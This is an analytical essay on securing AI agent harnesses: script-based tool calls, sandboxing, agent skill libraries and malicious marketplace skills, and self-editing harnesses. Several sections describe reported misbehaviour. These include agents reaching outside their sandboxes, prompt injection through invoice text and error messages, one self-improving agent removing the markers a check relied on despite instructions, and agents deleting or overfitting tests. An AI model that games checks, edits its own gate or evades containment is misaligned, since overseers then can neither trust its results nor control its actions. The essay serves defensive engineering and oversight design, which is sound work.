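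Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) reported that programmatic calls cut average token use by 37% on complex research tasks. The current documentation shows that the saving depends on the task. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, billed input tokens fell by about 38% with no change in accuracy. On τ²-bench, where each step needs only one or two calls, scores stayed the same and the cost rose by about 8%.

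Rai (2026) tested the method independently in *Beyond Plain MCP* and fixed the main analysis before running the final tests. Three open-weight models worked in a simulated company with 42 tools. Scripts cut token use by 70% to 90%. The success rate rose from 85.7% to 99.2% for one model and from 36.1% to 55.5% for another, while the third model's gain was too small to rule out chance. Much of the benefit depended on telling the model what each tool returns. Without that information, the success rates of two models fell to 66.4% and 16.0%, well below their results with ordinary tool calls. Rai wrote the descriptions by hand, and published MCP servers often lack them, so the gains could be smaller in practice.

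### Scripts over listed tools, or a shell

A script can be limited to a list of typed tools, or it can run in a shell and use any program on the machine. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 174 tasks in a simulated software company and 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law. The table shows average scores, which give credit for partly finished tasks.

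| Interface | Software company: Opus 4.8 | Software company: GPT-5.5 | Professional analysis: Opus 4.8 | Professional analysis: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools, called directly | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Scripts over the same typed tools | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Shell alone | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |

The shell also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens than direct tool calls, and adding typed tools to it brought no detectable gain. Mak and colleagues recommend the shell where an operator can isolate it, and scripts that call typed tools where security or compliance rules require a fixed list of tools.

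The gap may overstate how much worse an agent does with a fixed list of tools. The software-company benchmark came without typed tools, so the researchers wrote 60, and the model might have scored higher with a better set. Liu and Han found no such gap on coding tasks, where Claude Code did about as well without its shell. But the accounts firm can't assume that its own agent would do as well without a shell.

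### A program that nobody could review

Adam and colleagues' summaries of a tool's effects require the tool's code in advance. The model writes its script moments before the script runs, so a check has to be quick and usually automatic. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, limits what any such check can do. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the program has that property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example of whether an agent stays within its refund limit.

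Suppose the firm had a checker that could read any script and correctly determine whether it would ever violate P by paying an unregistered account. Take any program H that makes no payments, and write a script that runs H and then pays unregistered account 999. That script violates P exactly when H finishes, so the checker could determine whether any such program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in general, so the checker cannot exist.

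*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for the sequence of actions a program performs, whether or not the program ever finishes. It also shows that running a harmful program for long enough will expose it, but no procedure can confirm the safety of every safe program, because a script that has done no harm so far might still do harm on its next step.

The theorem in *The Two Boundaries* (2026) rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker can still refuse any script it doesn't understand, though it will also refuse some harmless ones. The firm can also check the script's actions while it runs. The paper is therefore too pessimistic in concluding that anyone who gives an agent an unrestricted programming language cannot govern it by analysing its programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) cites work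 by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, who showed that static analysis can enforce only the policies that an algorithm can decide. Monitors can enforce some policies that static analysis can't, such as P. The gate does not have to predict whether a script will try to pay account 999, because it can wait for the request and refuse it.

Monitoring works only if the gate receives enough information to evaluate an action. A call to `pay_supplier` contains an account number, but the text of a shell command may show very little about its effects. The effect of `python convert.py` depends on what `convert.py` contains when the command runs, and an earlier command may have rewritten it. *ParseGap* (2026) defines a command's effects as a function of its text, the files inside and outside the workspace, and the variables the shell inherits, which the shell fills in only at run time.

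Many gates split a command into parts, apply their rules to the parts and then pass the original text to the shell, which interprets it again. *ParseGap* distinguishes two ways this can fail. The gate and the shell may split the text differently, so that the gate approves one command and the shell runs two. Or they may split it the same way, but a permitted program's arguments produce an effect that the rules were meant to prevent. Meged's first finding in the Claude Code pipeline was a similar mismatch. Tether avoids such mismatches by checking system calls instead of text.

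### What P needs once the agent has a shell

Adding `run_shell` to the accounts agent breaks the proof's assumption that only the agent's loop can make the bank pay. To restore P, the firm has to establish three things:

- No script can obtain the bank credentials. NVIDIA notes that the usual advice to supply secrets as environment variables is reasonable when only the firm's own code runs in a container, but an agent that can run commands there can read them.
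- No script can edit the supplier register, the gate or the harness's other code.
- No script can reach another program that is able to make payments.

A separate payment service that holds the credentials would meet the first condition. Cloudflare's Code Mode similarly gives the generated code a function for sending requests and keeps the credential outside the sandbox. But that function can send many kinds of request, so a gate in front of it has to work out what each one will do from its method and path.

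Programmatic tool calls can preserve P without a shell. Each call still reaches the harness, so the harness can send it through the same gate, whatever the script does between calls. The documentation of both large providers points to some details that developers could miss:

- Anthropic's `strict` setting for tool arguments doesn't work with programmatic calls, so the harness should check their types itself.
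- Anthropic's running script stops waiting for a result after about four minutes, and the model typically tries the call again. If a person takes five minutes to approve a payment, the harness may receive a second request for the same invoice. A gate that records payments would refuse it.
- OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends direct calls for actions that change something or need approval, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary." It also tells developers to check the arguments and permissions of every call, even one that comes from a program running on OpenAI's servers.

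The accounts firm could follow OpenAI's advice by letting scripts read and sort the invoices, while the model requests each payment directly.

### What sandboxes block and what they trust

A firm that wants to keep the shell has to confine it. Developers often combine several of these methods:

| Method | What it blocks | What must work correctly | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions on a process | Access to unlisted files, network connections and some system calls | The operating system's kernel and the list of rules | Any misuse of the listed files |
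| Container | Sight of the host's other files and processes | The kernel, which it shares with the host, and its own settings | Flaws in the kernel, and any folder or credential that somebody passes into it |
| Lightweight virtual machine | Direct contact with the host's kernel, since it runs its own | The software that runs the virtual machine | Shared folders and network connections |
| Copy-on-write files | Changes to the real files until somebody accepts them | The file layer, and the check before acceptance | Reading files, and sending data out |
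| Network proxy | Connections to unlisted addresses | The list, and the absence of any other route out | Anything a script can do at a listed address |

An agent's programs can also run in a runtime for a single programming language. OpenAI runs each generated JavaScript program in a new runtime without direct network access, a general file system or the ability to start other programs. Cloudflare's runtime has no files or environment variables and blocks outside requests by default. Such a runtime offers less to attack than a shell, but it can't run the firm's existing programs for converting scanned documents.

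Each method replaces trust in the script with trust in something else. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) treats the execution environment as trustworthy only if its isolation and run-time controls work correctly. That condition can fail. Several laboratories disclosed in 2026 that agents under test had reached outside systems, sometimes through misconfigured environments. A failed attempt to reach an unlisted address from inside the sandbox shows only that this route is closed.

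Even a perfect sandbox would permit harm through the channels the agent needs for its work. Suppose the shell is used only to convert scanned invoices into text, and it can write only to the folder that `read_invoice` reads. A script that misreads €1,200 as €12,000 stays inside the sandbox, and P still holds, but the agent overpays a registered supplier. The firm could catch the error by comparing the amount with a purchase order that the script can't edit.

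Copying files out of the sandbox is another permitted way for code to leave it. NVIDIA recommends restricting writes to a workspace from which nothing is run. This advice is hard to follow with coding agents, because people want to run the code the agents write. The team then has to review the changes before accepting them, as it would a colleague's.

Isolation also adds overhead that the token savings don't include. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* lists sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring as overhead that direct tool calls avoid. Rai's experiments ran scripts in a process with resource limits, not in a container, so they don't include the delay or expense of stronger isolation.

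### The case for readable programs

A script also gives an auditor a written rule to check, which a series of tool calls does not. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei et al., 2026) describes code as a medium that a harness can execute, inspect and keep as a record of progress. The six-line script contains the rule for leaving out an invoice, so a reader can see that it would also wrongly skip an invoice that mentions an "undisputed" balance. If the model had chosen the payments one at a time, it might have made the same mistake without writing down any rule.

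Programs can check scripts too. Rai suggests giving the model typed descriptions of the tools so that an analyser can check a script for calls that don't match them, but leaves this to future work. Taint analysis can also track data further in the script than in the twelve-line loop, where the analyser lost track of the invoice text when it entered the model. In the script, it can follow the text from `read_invoice` through `parse` to the payment. A harness could also accept only a small language in which every loop runs over a finite list and every call names a known tool. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to languages that are limited enough, and a checker could then establish before the run that the script makes at most ten payments.

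Scripts can also reduce exposure to prompt injection. If a script processes an invoice without passing its text to the model, instructions hidden in the invoice can't influence the model, much as CaMeL protects its planner. The script's protection is incomplete because outside text can still reach the model through the script's output or an error message. Felendler and colleagues treat error messages as an implicit control channel, since the model often receives them word for word and uses them to write its next program.

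If the model doesn't see the results, it also can't use its judgement at each step. Suppose an invoice carries a note that a corrected version will follow next week. A model reading the note would probably hold the payment, but the script checks only for the word "disputed", so it pays. Q therefore depends on whether the model anticipated such notes when it wrote the script. Anthropic and OpenAI advise against scripts for tasks where the model should reason about each result.

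Reading the scripts also takes time. On the professional-analysis tasks in Mak and colleagues' study, agents with only a shell made a median of 7.5 tool calls per task, and the median call contained 12 lines of code. A typical task therefore produces roughly 90 lines of new code, which few people would read in full before approving a run. Keeping a log of each script and the tool calls it made is more practical, and both Anthropic and OpenAI return the script and link each call to it. An auditor can then trace a wrong payment to the line that caused it. The log doesn't show why the model wrote that line. It also doesn't show which script the model will write for the August invoices, unless the agent saves this one and uses it again.

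## Skills and tools that agents write and keep

If the accounts agent saves its July script and runs it again in August, the firm has one program to review and test instead of a new one every month. But with the script added, the agent is no longer quite the system the firm audited. Agents can write skills themselves, get them from colleagues or download them from public collections.

### From a solved task to a stored skill

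The idea goes back to *Voyager* (2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and builds its own library of skills without retraining the model. *VoyagerVision* (2025), which extends it, describes the loop:

1. A "curriculum agent" picks a task to suit the surroundings and the items the agent is carrying.
2. An "action agent" writes JavaScript code for the task, and the game runs it.
3. A critic checks whether the task succeeded. If it failed, the critic's feedback goes into another attempt.
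4. The agent saves successful code, which later programs can use as a building block.

According to *EvoSkill* (2026), Voyager kept its programs in a database that finds entries by similarity of meaning. Most current agents use files instead. In the SKILL.md format, which nine of the eleven harnesses studied by Barbaste and colleagues support, a skill is a folder containing a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts. The accounts agent could save its method like this, with the July script beside it as `pay.py`:

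```
---
name: pay-monthly-invoices
description: Pay one month's supplier invoices, except disputed ones.
---
Ask the user which month to pay. Run pay.py with the first and last
invoice numbers. List the payments made.
```

The harness loads only a skill's name and description when a session starts. The model reads the instructions if a request matches the description, and the script can run without entering the context.

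People still write most skills. Barbaste and colleagues did find some written by agents, and one of their eleven systems, Hermes, revises its own.

### Whether the skills help

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks with 18 combinations of model and harness. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In three of the combinations, agents also wrote their own skills before starting, and their pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no skills. Some agents never found the skills they had written, some spent effort writing skills that they needed for the task, and some followed wrong instructions that were confidently worded.

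Voyager, by contrast, saved a method only after it had succeeded. *Skill∞* (2026) revises skills automatically and accepts a fix only when a test run shows progress on the failure. With these skills, the agent passed 60.7% of runs on the same benchmark, more than with human-written skills. Testing a skill may therefore matter more than whether a person or an agent wrote it, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

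A skill library can become harder to use as it grows. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), GPT-4o and a smaller version chose the right skill more than 90% of the time from up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time from 200. Results with newer models are less discouraging. *Skill-Use* (2026) found that performance dropped between one skill and ten, then changed little up to 30. In most failed runs, the model used no skill. In *Graph-of-Skills* (2026), GPT-5.2 Codex still did marginally better at 200 skills without a retrieval system to narrow the choice, but its token use tripled between 500 and 2,000 skills.

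Retrieval keeps token use down but introduces errors. *SkillZip* (2026) reports that one retriever's rate of confusing similar skills rose from 8.5% to 48.2% as the library grew from 200 skills to 100,000.

### What accumulation does to an audit

An audit covers only the skills that exist when it is done. P still holds after the agent adds skills if every payment still goes through the gate, but the firm's test results may no longer apply, because a new skill changes what the model reads.

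Errors also last longer in a saved skill. If the model wrote a new script each month, it might not repeat July's mistake with "undisputed" balances in August. The saved skill repeats it every month, and so does any skill that calls it. But correcting the skill once fixes every later run.

The number of possible skill combinations grows faster than the library. A library of *n* skills has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 200 skills make 19,900 pairs. At five minutes a pair, one reviewer would need about 1,660 hours to check them all, and the 1.3 million groups of three would still be unchecked.

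Two harmless skills, like two harmless tools, can be dangerous together. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) looked for ten risky combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data out, among skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. Of 1,520 skills, 651 contained none of the combinations alone. A scanner flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of these 651 skills. Because the scanner infers a skill's abilities from patterns in its text, a person, helped by two models, checked 200 of the flagged cases. Only about 18% of the flags were valid, which suggests that roughly 4% of all the pairs are risky.

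The researchers then tested whether models would act on such a combination by fetching and running an outside program. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to do so in all 39 trials where the prompt directly asked for it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. But in a control experiment, compliance was highest with no skills installed, at 17 of 18 trials. The agent already had a shell, so the skills probably added little to what it could do. Checking pairs of skills should matter more for an agent that gets its abilities only from its skills.

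A second benchmark, *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026), found almost no harm from individual skills but attack success above 33% when it combined them. It used purpose-built scenarios, so it shows that such failures can happen but not how common they are.

### Audits of public collections

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, searched two public registries for malicious skills:

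1. Pattern matching, with a model reading the instructions, narrowed 98,380 skills to 4,287 candidates.
2. The researchers ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded its activity. Of these, 762 did something suspicious.
3. Two researchers reviewed the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

A single actor published more than half of the 157 skills, and the registries removed all 157. The count is probably too low, because the first step dismissed 94,093 skills without running them, and each container stopped after 60 seconds.

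Other audits used different definitions. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) counted vulnerabilities, whether deliberate or not. *SkillProbe* (2026) checked the most downloaded skills on ClawHub against security rules. For *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), the security company Snyk confirmed malicious skills by hand but did not have time to review everything its detectors had flagged. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) collected the verdicts of the marketplaces' own scanners.

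| Audit | What it counted | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Malicious behaviour, confirmed by running and review | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | Malicious skills, confirmed by hand | 76 of 3,984 (1.9%) |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% of 31,132 |
| *SkillProbe* | Violations of security rules | 759 of 2,500 (30.4%) |
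| Holzbauer and colleagues | Flags from one of ClawHub's scanners | 5,973 of 14,244 (41.9%) |

The scanners seldom flag the same skills. Five of them examined the same 27,111 skills, and at least one flagged 8,402, but all five flagged only 33. Holzbauer and colleagues then compared 2,887 flagged skills with the GitHub projects that contained them, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This supports the view that most flags are false alarms, but 0.52% is probably too low. It leaves out ClawHub, and it doesn't count malicious skills inside projects that look respectable.

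Scanners also miss malicious skills. *MalSkills*, a 2026 study of seven registries, flagged 620 skills as malicious and confirmed 400 of them. Of those 400, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that already used scanners.

### Scanners on code and prose

A malicious skill can contain a harmful script, harmful instructions or both. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They used a model to generate most of the malicious skills and kept only those that misbehaved when an agent ran them.

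| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner (rules and a model) | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (a model) | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan (rules) | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal (many antivirus engines) | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Most scanners did worse when the attack was in a skill's prose instructions than when it was in its code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of those in instructions. Sentry caught 97.6% of attacks in instructions, according to the paper's results section, although the abstract reports that the strongest scanner "collapses" on them. Sentry's weakness is false alarms. Harmless skills also install software, request access tokens and include instructions for the agent's behavior, so a scanner has to determine whether the skill's task justifies these actions.

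False alarms matter more when malicious skills are rare. If 0.16% of a collection is malicious, as Liu and colleagues found, Sentry would correctly flag about 157 skills per 100,000 and wrongly flag 23,400 at its benchmark rates. VirusTotal would correctly flag about 35 and wrongly flag 100, but miss 125 malicious skills. Harmless skills in real collections may be easier to classify than those in the benchmark, which the researchers matched to the malicious ones. Catch rates also depend on the sample of malicious skills. VirusTotal's was 66 percentage points higher on malicious skills collected from the wild, 81% of which came from two accounts.

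### Controls on admission

A firm could require each skill to declare its capabilities, such as reading files or contacting particular websites, and refuse to install any skill that would break a rule in combination with those already installed. Wang and colleagues built a checker that does this in under a millisecond, but it detects only the ten combinations they specified. The firm would also need to enforce the declarations, for example with the small sandboxes that Adam and colleagues place around each effect.

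The firm can pin skills as it pins tool definitions. This matters because some marketplaces link to skills on GitHub instead of hosting them, and Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that depended on seven abandoned repositories whose names an outsider could claim. They recommend keeping a fixed copy of each version and authenticating publishers more strongly. For a skill the agent wrote itself, a signature adds little unless a person reviews the skill before signing it.

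Testing a skill on admission can show whether it works, which marketplace ratings mostly do not. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) reports that the ratings assess a skill's safety, quality and readiness but not whether it works in a new setting. But a few test runs can mislead. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) reanalysed 7,554 SkillsBench runs and found no task on which skills did statistically significant harm, although raw scores had dropped on some. They also tested a rule that grants or withholds skills according to the agent's score without them. The rule appeared to gain 2 to 3 points, but it gained 4 to 7 when they shuffled the labels so that skills could have no effect. With few runs per task, an unusually low score tends to be followed by a higher one even if skills make no difference.

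Skills also go out of date, for instance when the bank changes its interface. An expiry date would force the firm to retest the invoice skill or remove it. *SkillOps* (2026) maintains a library by removing degraded skills. As the test library grew from 200 to 2,000 skills and the degraded share rose from 15% to 90%, SkillOps still completed 80.5% of tasks, over 31 percentage points more than the next-best method. Size and decay rose together, so the test doesn't show which harmed the other methods more. Removing a skill can also break others that call it, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) found no general way to keep a library's indexes and metadata consistent through such changes.

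### A proof that a skill stays within its declaration

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes a machine-checked proof for skills with dangerous capabilities. If *D* is the set of capabilities a skill declares, and *C*(*t*) is the set that appears in the record *t* of a session, the aim is to show that *C*(*t*) ⊆ *D* for every session. The proof has three layers:

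1. A static analysis reads each script and computes a set of effects that includes everything the script could do. All of them must be in *D*. If a script generates and runs new code, the analysis assumes it can do anything.
2. The harness accepts a tool call only if its capability is in *D*.
3. A solver searches all sessions up to a fixed length, typically about 100 calls, for a change in the outside world without a matching approval in the log. In longer sessions, the harness makes the same check as it runs.

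The harness repeats these checks whenever it loads the skill, so a skill edited after signing loses its verified status. In Metere's worked example, the first layer found that a script for summarising web pages also wrote to an undeclared folder.

Like the proof of P, this one covers any request the skill's prose might lead the model to make, and relies on the harness to refuse undeclared ones. It therefore doesn't show which declared actions the model will take. The invoice skill has to declare payments, so the proof would still hold if the skill's instructions told the model to pay every invoice twice. Metere also excludes secrets that the model reveals in an ordinary message, because sending one uses no capability.

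Many public skills contain no script, so the first layer would have nothing to analyse. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in only 12% to 16% of skills from three of their four sources, and in 44% of skills from the fourth, ClawHub.

Several of Metere's claims are stronger than the argument supports. The definition of *C*(*t*) includes refused calls, but no harness can stop a model from making such calls, so the proof shows only that undeclared actions don't take effect. Metere also claims to rule out leaks between skills. But a skill that may read files can pass data through the model's context to one that may contact the network, while both stay within their declarations.

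The published software is weaker than the method described in the paper. It uses text patterns instead of full static analysis, so it can miss effects, and it replaces the solver with a search of every sequence of calls. With three declared capabilities and 100 calls, there are 4¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10⁶⁰, far too many to search. Metere elsewhere describes this kind of search as practical for up to eight calls.

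Once a skill passes, the harness no longer requires a person to approve its declared irreversible actions. The proof for the invoice skill doesn't prevent a payment to the right supplier for the wrong invoice, and the user would lose the chance to stop it.

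## Agents that revise their own orchestration code

Saved skills add to a harness, usually without changing its loop or gate, but models can change those parts too. A model may write harness code that people review and merge. An automated search may try many versions of a harness and keep whichever scores best on a benchmark, using the score in place of human review. Or an agent may edit its own files while it works, sometimes with no check before the change takes effect.

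### Harness code that people merge

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the company's own figure and covers all its code, not only harnesses. It doesn't show how closely people read the code before merging it.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied review at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, and monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3. Part of that rise was a company-wide trend, so He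 and colleagues estimated that AI use multiplied the number by about 1.46.

Review capacity did not keep up. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. Automated review filled much of the gap:

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
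| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers reverse a change only when they notice a fault in it. If a merged change let one tool skip the accounts agent's gate, nobody would reverse it until a payment went wrong.

The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by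 people together with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

A team short of reviewers can reserve them for the code that matters most. In the accounts agent, a person could read every change to the gate, the register and the payment tool, and leave changes to the user interface to automated review. This works only if the team has identified every sensitive file.

### Searching for a better harness

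Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, automated the revision of a coding agent's harness while keeping the model fixed. The first version had only a shell. Each round of the search goes as follows:

1. The current harness attempts every task in a benchmark at least twice.
2. The system compares the results with the predictions from the previous round and reverses edits that didn't help.
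3. A debugging agent reads the logs and reports why tasks failed or succeeded.
4. Another agent edits the prompts, tools, skills, memory or middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools). For each edit, it records which tasks it expects to fix and which it might break.

Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised GPT-5.4's pass rate on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%, a gain of six or seven tasks. Codex scored 71.9%. About a third of the tasks that the editing agent predicted it would fix did improve, roughly five times the rate from guessing, but it predicted only 11% of the tasks that broke. A reviewer could use these recorded predictions to learn the purpose of an edit, but not to judge its risks.

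The search chose the best version by its score on the same 89 tasks that had guided the edits, so some of the gain may come from luck or from fitting those tasks. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Lin and colleagues found that the finished harness solved 75.6%, two tasks more than the original harness (75.2%), and used 12% fewer tokens. The finished harness also raised the scores of three other companies' models by 5.1 to 10.1 points, but those tests used the same 89 tasks.

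Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested the method on tasks the search had not used. They divided a corrected version of the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the final test. Across three models, the average score on the final test was 63.2% both before and after the search. They also tried a simpler method with the same budget, running the original harness five times on each task and keeping any attempt that passed the task's tests. This scored 82.0%, compared with 69.7% for a single attempt with the revised harness. The simpler method works only where tests are available to pick the successful attempt.

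Their version of the search was weaker than the original. It ran five rounds instead of ten, attempted each task once per round, and omitted a component that looks for ideas in outside sources. A test on 34 tasks could also miss a gain of a few points. Still, a firm that lets a search revise its harness should judge the result on tasks the search did not use.

Seong and colleagues propose automating the design of the search as well, but their proposal has no published results. An outer loop can edit the evaluator's instructions and the scoring function, and it keeps whichever procedure produces the highest scores. Those scores come from the evaluator, so a more lenient evaluator could look like progress. To prevent this, people would have to keep a separate test that neither loop can edit.

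### Agents that rewrite themselves

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite increased its expected utility. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with tests, because it is usually impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will help. The system starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. It picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

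After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on part of SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and a way to make several attempts and choose among them. When the original agent made all the changes instead, progress soon levelled off, so the improved agents were apparently better at improving agents. The best agent also solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a separate coding benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the original. This gain carried over to new tasks, unlike the one that Wang and colleagues tested, possibly because the older models that Zhang and colleagues used needed more help from the harness. One run took about two weeks.

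These agents changed their code between tests, but others change it during a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which revises its own tools while fixing a software issue, and Gödel Agent, which changes its own program as it runs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. By contrast, agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the rules for choosing agents and keeping the archive.

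Editing a harness during a task can help a great deal. Wang and colleagues tested agents on 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the player has to work out the rules, and let some of the agents write their own tools, skills, memory and hooks (code that the harness runs at set points). Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 with this ability and 43.3 without it, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2 with it and 21.1 without. They attribute the gains to the tasks being hard and unfamiliar and giving detailed feedback. Paying invoices is more routine, so the accounts firm would probably gain less.

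### When a benchmark becomes the target

A search or a self-editing agent keeps whatever raises its score, including changes that defeat the purpose of the check. Sakana AI, which took part in the research on the Darwin Gödel Machine, described such a case in its 2025 announcement. In a side experiment, the system was supposed to stop the model from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version scored well by removing the markers the check relied on, despite an instruction not to. The false claims continued, but the check no longer detected them. The researchers found the change because the archive recorded every version.

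*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) cites two benchmarks that show the same tendency in ordinary coding. In SpecBench, leading agents passed nearly all the tests they could see but failed hidden tests of the same requirements, and some programs had memorised the visible test inputs. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by departing from it, and some agents deleted the tests.

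Lin and colleagues limited tampering by letting the editing agent write only to the harness's folder. The agent could read the logs, the model's settings and the program that scores the tasks, but it couldn't change them, so it couldn't raise its score by switching off the scorer or choosing a stronger model. Permitted edits can still overfit the benchmark. One change the search kept added a final step that imitated the benchmark's own check. Such a step may make an agent more careful in general, or it may help only on tasks that are checked the same way.

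The accounts firm would face the same problem if it scored each version of its harness by the number of invoices paid without a complaint. A search could improve the score by removing the step that asks the user about doubtful invoices. P would still hold, but the agent would probably pay more invoices that the user wanted to hold back.

### Tests by the author of the code

Agents that write code often write tests for it too. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 runs of mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of tasks and wrote new test files on 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote them on 97.6%. The files contained about five print statements for every assertion, so the agents were largely using them to see what the program did.

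The researchers then changed the prompts to encourage test writing in two models and discourage it in two others. The number of solved tasks changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and no difference was statistically significant. Discouraging tests cut Kimi's input tokens by 49%. The data don't rule out a small benefit from tests, but the presence of an agent's own tests is weak evidence that its fix is correct.

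Tests may also repeat their author's misunderstanding or miss cases the author never considered. Sion and April measured the value of a separate tester on three small web services with written requirements. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. A verifier then wrote tests from the requirements alone and added more after reading the code. To compare the tests, they planted 46 faults in a correct version of the services.

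| Author of the tests | Planted faults detected | Tests that wrongly failed correct code |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| The same model, without the builder's conversation | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5, from another company | 85.1% | 2.3% |

The builder's programs passed the hidden tests every time, so the study provides no evidence about deliberate cheating or how often verifiers catch an agent's real mistakes. In one service, the label that prevents a retried payment from going through twice had to belong to the user, not the login session. The builder got this right but never tested it, so a later change could have broken it unnoticed. The builder's tests never caught a planted fault that tied the label to the session, or a similar planted fault, while the fresh verifier's tests caught them in 6 of 10 chances.

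A second company's model did not add to the faults caught, but Sion and April compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been the weaker tester for these services. The fresh verifier also had no advantage on one of the three services, where it and the builder caught the same 14 of 15 faults.

Separate testing can also go wrong. The study's test runner mishandled 282 valid tests, which then appeared to fail. A release gate that relied on the fresh verifier's raw results would have blocked correct programs in 14 of 15 cases, or in 8 with the test runner fixed. A firm that uses such a gate needs someone to settle disputes between the builder and the verifier.

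### Approvals and proofs after an edit

Approval covers only the version of the code that was reviewed. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a new version about every four hours on average, and the search by Lin and colleagues produced one about every three. A careful review could easily take longer than that, so the approved version would be out of date by the time the review ended.

Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes tying each approval to a fingerprint of the exact version of the code and of the policy in force. The system rechecks both immediately before it merges or releases the code, and if either has changed, the approval is no longer valid. The record of what people approved must be stored where the agent can't write to it. The paper presents a design and reference software but no evidence from production use. Because every edit needs a new approval,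 the method suits a harness that changes weekly better than one that changes every few hours.

If the agent can edit its gate, the proof of P fails as well. The proof covers every reply from the model because the function step(*s*, *m*) stays the same whatever *m* is. In a self-editing agent, the gate's code *g* is part of the state, and a reply can replace *g* with a new gate *g*′. The second part of the proof depends on every payment passing through *g*, which is no longer true. Even a model that isn't hostile might remove a check because refusals kept interrupting its work.

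The firm can restore the proof by moving the gate and the register into a separate payment service, as it would for an agent with a shell. The agent could then rewrite its entire harness and still be unable to pay an unregistered account, so the loop would no longer belong to the trusted computing base for P. This assumes that the agent cannot reach the service's code or the accounts of the people who maintain it. A person would also have to repair any fault in the gate, because the agent could not.

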